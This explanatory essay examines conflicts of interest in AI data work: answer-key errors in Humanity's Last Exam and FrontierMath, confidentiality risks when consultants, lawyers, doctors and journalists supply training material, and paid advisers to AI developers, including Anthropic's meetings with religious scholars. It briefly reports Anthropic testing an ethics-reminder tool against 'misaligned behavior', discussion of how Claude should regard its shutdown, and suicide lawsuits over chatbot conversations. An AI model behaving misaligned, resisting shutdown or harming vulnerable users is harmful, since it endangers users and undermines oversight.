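Humanity's Last Exam is a public test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, built by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI. It was made to measure models, but the way its organisers recruited and rewarded experts shows how a bonus for model failures can affect their work.

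The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam let anyone submit a question, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Everyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which may have been worth more than $500 to a graduate student.

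*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) screened each question by giving it to several leading models of the time. A question that required an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then read these questions, but the organisers did not expect them to fully verify a solution that would take more than five minutes to check.

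The entry test concentrates mistakes. If authors had the wrong answer in only 3% of the 70,000 attempts, 2,100 questions would be faulty, and nearly all of them would pass, because a model that gave the correct answer would be marked wrong. They would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed. Some attempts were probably repeat tries at the same question, so the real numbers will differ. The effect does not depend on anyone being greedy or careless, but an author who kept rewording a question until every model failed would add to it, since each new wording could introduce an ambiguity.

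FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, later checked the chemistry and biology questions using its own literature-searching software and human experts. It found that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading according to published research, The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that, of the 321 questions FutureHouse examined, research supported the answers to about half, and the verdict on about a fifth depended on interpretation.

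The organisers did their own audits, first giving a sample of 200 questions to experts at leading American universities and letting the question writers reply to objections. They then removed or revised questions with similar faults across the set and repeated the exercise with another 200. The experts still disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. In biology, chemistry and health they disagreed with about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. Much of the gap between FutureHouse's figure and the organisers' therefore comes from the rule for counting an error. Both had a stake in the result, since FutureHouse was demonstrating a product and the organisers were defending their test, but even the lower figure is high for an answer key.

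Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the revised questions needed repair only to the written explanation, so not all of them had wrong answers. The official answer to one question, about a patient with paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, put the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem.

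Their test results allow a better estimate. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose by 38 percentage points on text-only questions where they had changed the question or its answer, and by 10 points across all the text-only questions. If its score on the untouched questions stayed the same, they must have changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the set, and some of those changes corrected only notation. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and has an interest in a test that suits them. The team also used models to flag suspicious questions and propose repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the procedure could still tilt the corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

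None of these audits shows that the prizes caused the errors. Ríos attributes the high error rate to the rule that models had to fail the questions, and that rule would have concentrated mistakes even if no author had been paid. The five-minute limit let more mistakes through. Some questions drew on an author's own unpublished experiments, which an outside expert can hardly check. At least 1,950 of the 2,500 questions won no money. Comparing them with the winners wouldn't isolate the effect of the prizes, because all the authors could compete and the organisers picked the winners for quality. A fair test would randomly assign authors a flat fee or a bonus, put their questions through the same filter and review, and count the errors.

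### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, the research group that surveyed makers of simulated work tasks, found even more errors in FrontierMath, a set of original problems that mathematicians had both written and reviewed. Epoch AI developed the set with funding from OpenAI, and each problem typically takes a specialist several hours.

At first the errors looked rare. Epoch AI arranged second reviews for a random sample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In a later analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of these errors were real.

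The corrected version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Errors were about as common in the main set, where Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of 300 problems (43%), as in the harder research-level set, where it corrected or removed 19 of 50 (38%). Research-level problems were more often impossible to fix, though, and Epoch AI removed seven of the 50, compared with five of the 300 in the main set.

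The early second reviews found about an eighth of what the full audit found. The two figures may not count the same kinds of error, and Epoch AI added problems in between, but the difference suggests that expert review can miss many errors. A second mathematician can follow a long solution, find each step plausible and miss the same slip as its author. A reviewer who solved the problem independently would be more likely to notice the slip, but would need hours or days to do so.

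Epoch AI's change log gives the number of corrections but not their causes. In the Substack post *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, the commentator abvx claims, without giving a source, that many of the errors were lost minus signs, off-by-one counts, and correct answers copied wrongly into the checking program. If this is right, the problem writers made the kind of mistake that people make under any payment rule, and better checking would have helped more than a different bonus.

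Errors of this kind matter more when a developer trains on the questions. A wrong answer in a test's answer key makes a model look worse than it is. If the developer uses the same question to reward the model during training, a correct answer scores zero and training pushes the model towards the question writer's mistake.

### Holding back knowledge

An expert may hold back her best work to protect her job, even if she isn't trying to save effort. Kelley wrote in The Star that Mercor's contractors are helping to make their own jobs obsolete. A radiologist who believes this could write correct but ordinary cases and leave out the subtle signs that took her twenty years to learn.

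A radiologist acting alone would gain little by holding back her expertise. Suppose she stands to lose $500,000 in future earnings if models master her work, and one more honest task raises the chance of this by 1 in 100,000. The task costs her $5 in expected earnings, while an hour of the work might pay more than $100. Holding back would mostly protect other radiologists. It would make more sense if they all did it, but people who meet for a few days in a supplier's Slack channel, under contracts that require secrecy, would struggle to organise. Someone with rare knowledge may have more to gain from holding back, because a developer may have no other way to get that knowledge.

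A purely calculating expert might withhold what she knows for a gain of only $5 if nobody would notice. In the earlier model, that $5 replaces the cost of effort as the cost of honesty. With w = 100 and no future work, she does better by sharing if the supplier catches at least 1 case of withholding in 20. Withholding is hard to catch because a reviewer can notice that a sign is missing only if the reviewer already knows about it. Test questions with known answers don't help, since the expert answers those correctly. Screen monitoring doesn't help either, since a radiologist who leaves out a sign would still appear to be working hard.

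Some experts do try their hardest. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for Surge. Dagens PS reports that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gives them to the latest ChatGPT, which solves them within half an hour. His experience suggests that withholding expertise may achieve little if models can learn the same skill from other material. Foody expects that within ten years most jobs will largely consist of training AI agents. An expert who agrees has less to fear from sharing what they know, though Foody's company profits if people believe his prediction.

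Experts may not act on an incentive to withhold what they know. To test whether they do, a study could have the same radiologists write teaching cases twice, once for a developer and once for their own trainees, with equal pay and time. Independent specialists could then compare the two sets without knowing which was which. Diagnostic signs that appeared only in the trainees' cases would suggest withholding.

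## Experts' duties to employers, clients and professions

An expert can also share too much. Her most realistic material is usually work she did for an employer, client or patient, and she may have promised to keep it confidential. If so, a fee for sharing it gives her a conflict of interest.

### OpenAI's request for past work

In January 2026 the magazine *WIRED* reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from past or current jobs. According to a summary in Outlook Business, *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, the companies wanted the actual files, such as documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images and code, rather than descriptions of them. Contractors had to include both the original request, such as a manager's instruction, and the work they had delivered. OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken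 hours or days.

Adding a grader turns a pair like this into a simulated work task. In an internal document that *WIRED* saw, OpenAI said it wanted to measure how well models perform such tasks. According to Outlook Business, the material was for training as well as testing.

OpenAI told contractors to remove or anonymise personal information, confidential data and inside information such as unreleased product details. It pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool, "Superstar Scrubbing", to help. Lawyers objected that OpenAI was relying heavily on each contractor's judgment of what was confidential, and that both people and software could miss details buried in code or structured data. An intellectual property lawyer said OpenAI was "putting itself at great risk", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment.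 *WIRED* noted that it was unclear what contractual safeguards or audits the two companies had.

Suppose a consultant uploads a spreadsheet she made for a dairy company that was deciding which of its three plants to close. She deletes the names of the company and its staff but leaves the capacity of each plant, and anyone in the dairy trade might recognise the company from those three numbers. A reviewer who has never seen the original can't tell what she missed, and her former employer, which could, doesn't know she has uploaded the file.

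Anonymising the spreadsheet also doesn't change who owns it. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write as part of their jobs, so the consultant may have no right to sell even a fully anonymised file. The more thoroughly she anonymises it, the less valuable it is to OpenAI, because replacing the real costs with round numbers, for example, removes the oddities that made the file more useful than an invented one.

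Invented files avoid most of these problems. Kozak's team of social workers, for example, uses fictional cases. In its document, OpenAI described the tasks as "modeled off" work that contractors had done, which would allow a fictional version, but then told them to take existing pieces of work. The consultant might need two days to build a convincing fictional spreadsheet, but she could upload the real one in an hour.

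### What former employees may sell

Many companies will not sell their internal data to AI developers, since a bank, for example, has little reason to help automate banking. At a conference in October 2025, Foody said that developers were instead turning to these companies' former senior employees (Zeff, *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, 2025). He presented Mercor as one of the main channels between developers and former employees of investment banks, consulting firms and law firms.

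Mercor holds that professional know-how belongs to the individual, according to the website AI Productivity. Mercor also says it has "strict protocols" to keep confidential information out of training data. The first claim has considerable merit. A consultant who leaves her firm can usually take what she has learned to a new employer or teach it at a business school, and it is hard to see why she shouldn't be free to teach it to a model too.

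Training a model may differ from changing jobs because of scale. When a consultant changes jobs, one new employer gains her skill, but a developer can sell a model that has learned it to every firm in the industry. According to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you*, Danielle Li, a management professor at MIT, argues that once a model has absorbed expertise, it effectively stops belonging to the person who supplied it, who typically gets no extra pay. Her argument supports better pay for experts or caution about selling their expertise, but it doesn't show that a former employer owned that expertise.

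Much of what developers buy from experts is probably general skill. Bloomberg News' *Ex-McKinsey Consultants Are Training AI Models to Replace Them* (2025) describes a project, code-named Argentum, that hired close to 150 former consultants from McKinsey, Bain, Boston Consulting Group and other firms to train models on the industry's entry-level tasks. Skills that junior staff at several competing firms share are unlikely to be any one firm's secret.

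Visual effects artists told the *Wall Street Journal* that Mercor had also asked them for production work, including three-dimensional scenes with camera and motion data, according to Gizmodo's *AI Training Data Giant Mercor Is Reportedly Looking to Buy the Work*. Mercor replied that it "does not buy intellectual property", but the *Journal* found the words "looking to purchase" in Mercor's messages. An artist could legitimately sell a scene she made on her own time, but much of what Mercor asked for probably belongs to the studios that paid for it. PYMNTS reports that some plaintiffs who sued Mercor after its data breach also allege that it trained clients' models on materials that other companies may own. Mercor disputes their claims.

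### A valuation model rebuilt from memory

An expert's skill is easy to distinguish from an employer's secrets when someone copies a file, but harder when a former investment banker rebuilds from memory a valuation model she used for six years.

The core of her model is a standard method called discounted cash flow. It values a company by adding up the cash it should produce in future, with later cash counting for less. For two years of cash, C₁ and C₂, and a yearly discount rate r, the formula is

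value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)²

If a company will produce $110 million in cash next year and $121 million the year after, and the discount rate is 10%, each year's cash is worth $100 million today, for a total of $200 million. The formula for this calculation is in standard finance textbooks, so a banker who applies it to a listed company's published accounts is selling only her skill.

Suppose she also remembers that her bank adds 2.5 percentage points to the discount rate for family-owned shipping companies, an adjustment it worked out from dozens of its own confidential deals. At 12.5%, the same cash is worth about $193 million, so a rival that knew the adjustment could bid more accurately against the bank. The adjustment may well be a trade secret under American law, which can protect information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps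 to keep secret.

Having no file doesn't necessarily protect the banker. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that a former employee can misuse a trade secret he has only memorised, in that case a list of insurance clients. If the banker fills the spreadsheet with a client's profit forecasts from an unannounced merger, she breaches confidentiality whether or not the forecasts are the bank's trade secret.

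Suppose a banker is paid to build a financial model as AI training material. If a competent banker who had never worked at her bank could have built the same model from public sources, she is probably selling her own skill rather than her employer's confidential information. This test gives no clear answer for habits, such as the order in which she checks a forecast for mistakes. She may have learned them from one unusually good manager, but they have become part of how she works, and no employer could reasonably ask her to forget them.

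A supplier without access to the bank's internal information cannot easily apply this test. It could ask the banker to cite a public source for every number and adjustment, and leave out any without one. That would take time and exclude some of the knowledge that makes a former insider worth hiring.

Suppliers themselves also rely on trade secret law. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). Scale alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 proprietary documents to a personal account while he was in contact with Mercor, and that Mercor's staff discussed Scale's strategies and products with him. A court would have more trouble separating Ling's general experience from Scale's secrets in any such conversations than counting the downloads.

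### Lawyers

Lawyers owe their clients more secrecy than most employees owe an employer. Legal 500's *The Risk Radar* (2026) traces the duty to the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6, on which most states base their own rules. The duty covers all information relating to the representation of a client, whatever its source, and continues after the case ends. A lawyer generally needs the client's informed consent to reveal any of it. Under the association's commentary, lawyers may discuss a hypothetical case if there is no reasonable likelihood that a listener could identify the client or the situation.

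A lawyer's duty of confidentiality to clients can come up in this work. Mercor, for example, advertised for practising attorneys with an active licence and at least three years of practice that included advising clients. The work was to review a model's legal answers and check its claims against statutes, regulations and cases. A lawyer can do that from public sources without revealing anything about a client.

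Writing new questions is riskier, because a lawyer's best ideas probably come from her own cases. A divorce lawyer might write about a surgeon who hid money from his wife by buying a racehorse. Changing the names would do little to disguise the couple if they live in a small town where their neighbours know about the horse. She could make the surgeon a dentist and the horse a boat without changing the legal problem.

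Bar associations have mostly addressed lawyors as users of AI. In December 2025 the New York City Bar Association issued an opinion on applications that record and summarise conversations with clients. National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes* (2026) explains that lawyers who use these tools must consider, among other things, whether the maker uses the data to train models. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, also include a guideline on confidentiality. If lawyers must consider whether a notetaking tool will pass a client's words into training, they can hardly supply those words as training material themselves for a fee.

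A lawyer who discloses client information in a training task could also harm the client in court. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a man under criminal investigation had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports about his case. The court rejected his claim that attorney–client privilege protected the reports, partly because Anthropic kept what he typed and reserved the right to share it. Other courts have been more cautious, and one reasoned in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026) that AI systems are "tools, not persons". That reasoning would be little help with a training task, which other contributors and the supplier's staff may read. The privilege belongs to the client, so a lawyer's unauthorised disclosure may not end it, but the client might have to pay another lawyer to argue the point.

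### Doctors

The American Medical Association's code of ethics requires physicians to keep confidential what they learn in caring for a patient, and generally lets the patient decide who may see it. US federal privacy rules, known as HIPAA, allow hospitals and clinics to share records without consent once identifying details are removed. One accepted method removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, and dates more precise than a year. The hospital or clinic must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient.

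Gold reports that Chiao, the former Stanford teacher, bases her training questions on real scenarios from her decades in primary and emergency medicine. Nothing in Gold's account suggests that she identifies her patients. A scenario such as a child with a cough or fever fits millions of families, so it would not identify a particular patient.

Rare cases are harder to disguise, and developers are also more likely to need them because few appear in other training data. If a paediatrician writes about a girl with a rare metabolic disease whose twin brother died of it, the girl's relatives would recognise her without a name or date, and so might a nurse who had looked after her. The paediatrician could change more details, but in medicine the details affect the answer. Changing the girl's age from two to six would also change the dose, the normal heart rate and the likely diagnoses, so the paediatrician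 would have to work through the case again to make sure it was still correct.

A doctor can avoid the problem by asking the family. She could also combine several patients into one case, as medical textbook writers sometimes do, but she would still have to check that the combined case made clinical sense.

### Journalists

Journalists don't need a licence, so their duties come mainly from employers, contracts and voluntary codes. Under the code of the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, they should avoid conflicts of interest, disclose those they can't avoid, and refuse outside work that could compromise their impartiality. They must also protect sources they have promised anonymity, so they can't upload interview notes as examples of real work. A staff reporter usually can't sell her published articles either, because they belong to her employer, which may license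 its archive to developers itself.

Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes four freelance journalists who took AI work. Darius Osborne labels AI-generated videos for Meta and writes freelance articles in his spare time. If he offered an editor a story about Meta, the code would require him to disclose the job. He says he hardly uses his journalism skills at Meta, but his income from the company creates the conflict, whatever work he does there.

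Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI tracing how Grok reached its answers and correcting claims it had made up, especially about politics, crime and news. xAI then did not renew her contract. She no longer depends on xAI for money, but an editor might still want to know about the job before asking her to review Grok.

Osborne and Khan know which company they worked for, but Katya, who worked through Mercor, did not. A journalist in her position can tell an editor that she trains AI models for an unnamed developer, if her contract allows even that, but neither of them knows which companies she should avoid covering. The safest course would be to stop writing about AI developers, which is a lot to ask of a freelancer who took the work because journalism didn't pay enough.

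### How contributors defend the work

Chiao expects patients to look up symptoms with AI whether or not doctors help to train it, and she wants the answers to be safe and accurate. When a model's answer is misleading or alarmist, she rewrites it. She doesn't think she is teaching AI to take over her job, and hopes it will do the paperwork that keeps doctors from their patients.

Bettina Blass, a German journalist, spent a year and a half teaching a start-up's software to turn press releases and police alerts into news articles. She told the Reuters Institute that AI "won't go back in the bottle", so it makes sense for journalists to learn early how it will affect them. Others mainly needed the money. Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India, labelled data to pay her bills, although she said it "did not sit well" with her.

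Safety is a good reason for Chiao to correct a dangerous answer, and she can do that without exposing a patient. The argument that AI developers will get what they need anyway also works best for general skills. Blass taught the software to put the most important facts first, which thousands of journalists could have done, so refusing would have made little difference. But only a handful of people have the dairy company's spreadsheet, and if none of them uploads it, no developer will get it from a contributor.

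## Scholars, advisers and publishers paid by companies they judge

A philosopher who advises a developer on its model's values may also review the model in a newspaper or advise a parliament on how to regulate it. Her audience expects an independent opinion. If the developer pays her, or gives her anything else she would not want to lose, she has a conflict of interest when she publicly judges its conduct. A newspaper has the same conflict if it sells its archive to a developer and also reports on that developer.

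### What a critic could lose

An ethicist who thinks a chatbot gives callous advice to dying patients could lose her job for saying so in public if she works for the developer. Readers at least know who employs her. A consultant may depend less on the developer for her income, but she has to win each new contract, and readers who see only her university title won't know that the developer has paid her.

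A research grant often leaves a scholar free to publish what she finds. It is more likely to affect which question she picks, since she has to guess what the company would fund, and guess again when the grant that supports her doctoral students comes up for renewal. A content licence pays the institution instead of the writer. A reporter may gain nothing from it personally, while the publisher who sets her department's budget gains a good deal.

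Unpaid access can be harder to replace than money. If one foundation rejects a scholar's grant application, she can try another, but only the developer can show her its unpublished research. She also has a legitimate reason to want access, because she will write better criticism if she understands how the model works. She may soften a sentence so that she is invited again, even if nobody at the company threatens her.

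### Philosophers on the payroll

Developers now hire philosophers directly. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* names Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind, and reports that philosophy graduates can earn six-figure salaries at such companies. It also repeats OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. Most of them presumably advised the company without joining its staff.

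Askell and her colleagues wrote Claude's constitution, a document of about 29,000 words that describes the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its model. Anthropic uses it in training. In this work Askell resembles the raters who stand in for the developer in Coyne's scheme. She has no duty to be neutral about Anthropic's aims, and her salary is no more suspect than an in-house lawyer's. A conflict of interest arises when a staff philosopher publishes research on a question in which her employer has a stake, such as whether AI systems could be conscious. Some critics quoted by The Week fear that philosophy is becoming an "extension of the marketing function" of AI companies, though the article gives no example of a salary influencing a paper.

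AI developers' hiring can also influence philosophers they have not hired. Northeastern University runs a nine-week summer programme that teaches graduate students in ethics and philosophy of science about AI. The university's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* presents the programme as training in the skills that AI firms want. A student who hopes for one of these jobs has a reason to be careful about what she writes now, even though she has no payment to declare.

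### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

In late summer 2025 Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, looked for a religious thinker to discuss AI consciousness with. He chose Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian known for his work on moral status and animals, and arranged an introduction through the philosopher Peter Singer. Olah wanted a "safe person to talk about this really strange issue with", according to The Indian Express's version of the story, *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*.

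Larger meetings followed. On 30 and 31 March 2026, about 15 Christian scholars, clergy and business people met Anthropic staff at the company's San Francisco headquarters. A late April meeting included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. Anthropic says in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it has talked to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It plans to add legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions.

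In March the participants discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, and how it should regard its own shutdown. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* reports that they also asked whether Claude could be a "child of God". Brian Patrick Green, who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, told the newspaper that sentience was not central to the meetings.

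Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi who attended in April, told The Indian Express (*Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values*) that Olah and his colleagues implied a very high probability that Claude is conscious. Camosy denies that Anthropic pushed participants towards any view of Claude's moral status, and he concluded that current models have no significant moral status. Olah says he is uncertain.

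Elizabeth Dias interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers for The New York Times' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Many had arrived sceptical that AI models might have feelings or awareness and left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few became converts. They may have seen good evidence or come to like their hosts, and outsiders can't easily tell which because many participants had to sign agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research.

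### What may change, and who paid

Anthropic hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution's content, the values it trains Claude to embody and the behaviours it chooses to test. The constitution matters most of these, since Anthropic calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and aims to make its other guidance and training consistent with it. Aleteia (2026) reports that one participant, Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley and former technology executive, had contributed to earlier revisions of the constitution.

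The talks have led to one experiment so far. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation told Anthropic that a mentor can act as an external conscience when someone is under pressure to act against their values. The company then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Anthropic reports "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several of its own tests but gives no figures. It does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool.

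It is unclear whether Anthropic paid participants for their time. Neither the company's account nor the reports in The Washington Post and Scientific American mention fees. Anthropic did offer hospitality, including a private dinner in March and one at an expensive San Francisco restaurant in April. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk, says in a video that an AI system arranged his flight and hotel, presumably at Anthropic's expense. Hindustan Times reported in *San Francisco dinner and 'morality push'* that it could not verify the video.

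Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, cite studies in which small gifts from drug companies influenced physicians who assumed they were unaffected. People tend to return favours, including ones they didn't ask for. A dinner could influence a scholar in the same way, even though it is minor compared with the scholar's reputation and most guests would say it didn't affect them.

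### Does consultation buy respectability?

Anthropic had much to gain from the support of respected people. In March it was fighting the US government over military uses of Claude, and some of the Christian guests wondered at first whether it was looking for political allies. It is also preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, told The Indian Express that some technology leaders use religious language to attract attention and investment.

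Green rejects the charge of "ethics washing", a show of moral concern meant to improve a company's image. He found Anthropic's staff sincere, and told Scientific American that religious thinkers would quickly spot a pretence. All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post also thought the company sincerely wanted outside views. Another participant, writing for AI and Faith, described Anthropic's staff as thoughtful people "trying to build something genuinely good". AI and Faith advises technology companies on ethics, and its executive director was among the guests.

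These witnesses are worth listening to because they were present. But Anthropic chose and entertained them, and some may hope to return. Their testimony also concerns the company's motives, and a photograph with a bishop makes a company look just as respectable whether or not it is sincere. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests judging companies by their actions and the incentives in their business model, whatever their intentions.

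By that standard, useful evidence would be a change that required Anthropic to give something up. The reminder tool doesn't qualify, because a developer would want a better-behaved model anyway. Navon asked the company to give up much more. He argued that if Anthropic believed Claude might be conscious, it had to face what it meant to make Claude work for people. By his account, the company's representatives acknowledged the problem but answered that every AI lab was doing it and "At least we are being nice to ours." He called them "nice slave owners". Having access to the company clearly didn't stop him from criticizing it, but it doesn't seem to have given him much influence over its decisions.

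The best argument for taking part is that Anthropic will write rules for Claude with or without help. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and some ask about abortion, grief or the care of a dying parent. A hospital chaplain who refuses to advise a developer leaves those questions to people who may never have sat with a dying patient. Green says the company has blind spots and that this is "exactly why they want us there".

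Even severe critics of industry money accept part of this argument. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets. They would prefer laws that force companies to give independent researchers access.

The argument is a stronger case for giving advice than for giving it in private. Navon sent Anthropic a 35-page critique of the constitution from his tradition's perspective. The constitution is public, so such a critique needs no confidential research, and publishing it would let other rabbis disagree with it. Readers could also compare the advice with the next version of the constitution to see what the company had ignored.

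### Publishers that license their work

In its article on the March meetings, The Washington Post mentions that families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that followed intense conversations with chatbots. Soon afterwards, the newspaper discloses in brackets that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. Such partnerships may let a developer train on a publisher's articles, or only let its chatbot show summaries and links.

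The article is mainly about Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief rivals. A newspaper's interest in one developer can matter when it covers another, since a harsh article about Anthropic might please OpenAI. This one is fairly sympathetic to Anthropic and reports the lawsuits against OpenAI, so it shows no obvious sign of favouritism. But one article is weak evidence, because favouritism is more likely to stop an editor from assigning a story than to show in a published one.

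A licence can matter more to a publisher than its share of revenue suggests. Suppose a newspaper takes in $200 million a year, including $10 million from a licence, and spends $195 million. The licence brings in only 5% of revenue, but losing it would turn a $5 million profit into a loss of about $5 million, because the articles already exist and the paper would save very little by not licensing them. The people who sign the contract will know this, though the reporter who covers AI may not.

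Publishers can also have a financial reason to be hostile to AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023. In 2025 it licensed its articles to Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. The lawsuit and the licence could bias its coverage in different directions, so a reader who wanted to discount it for self-interest would have to decide how much each mattered.

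### Research and advocacy groups

Technology companies also pay groups that produce research and advice about technology. In 2016 Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI to study AI's influence on society and develop good practices. The human rights organisation Access Now later left after finding no sign that the partnership had changed the companies' attitudes. Abdalla and Abdalla report that other members complained that universities and charities had no power in the partnership and mainly lent it legitimacy.

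In another case they describe, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. Google has itself questioned work critical of the company from the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit group, because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, funded the group.

The companies in these cases did not order the papers and policy advice as training material, but models may have learned from some of them in pretraining. A model can learn a paper's argument without learning who paid for it, particularly if only a separate news story reports the funding.

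### How common company money is in AI ethics

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They looked for awards or grants from 14 large technology companies, including OpenAI. They could determine whether 149 of the professors had received direct funding from these companies, and 77 of those (52%) had.

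They then looked at the 49 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020. The table gives the results for this group. They could not establish some professors' ties, and the last column shows how much the share could change if those ties were known.

| Tie to a large technology company | Professors with a known answer | Had the tie | Possible share of all 49 |
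|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant or award | 33 | 19 (58%) | 39–71% |
| Any tie, including student funding and past jobs | 33 | 32 (97%) | 65–98% |

The 97% figure relies on broad definitions, which count a single internship as a tie and anyone with a single ethics paper as an ethics researcher. Ethics researchers were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, of whom 48 out of 83 (also 58%) had received some. All four universities are rich, and poorer ones may attract less company money.

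Abdalla and Abdalla also found 17 position papers on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had an author with a past or present tie to one of the companies. They showed that the conflict is common, but they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so they could not determine whether it changed anyone's conclusions.

Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. Between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers acknowledged a company, but only three of all the papers searched had an explicit conflict of interest statement. The search looked for particular phrases, so it could have missed statements worded differently, and thanking a company for its money is itself a partial disclosure. They also found at least as much discussion of social impact in industry papers as in academic ones,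 which is some evidence that company researchers don't avoid the subject.

Funding can shape a field even if every paper is honest. By 1986 the Council for Tobacco Research, which cigarette makers financed, had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla write that much of this research was sound, but that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. They suspect that funding has had a similar but milder effect on AI ethics, where researchers often treat fairness as a mathematical problem and pay less attention to questions about corporate power.

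### What drug trials show

Medicine has much better evidence on whether sponsorship is linked to different findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the research organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

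Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to show that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 other studies had a favourable result, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to have a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to say whether sponsorship made a difference.

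The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable findings, through biases that the standard checks miss. But nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. A company may test its most promising drugs, or compare them with weak rivals, and get a favourable result without influencing any researcher's judgment.

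*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found a similar pattern among 409 company-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The difference may arise because independent co-funders restrain companies, or because they prefer to back trials whose outcome is less certain.

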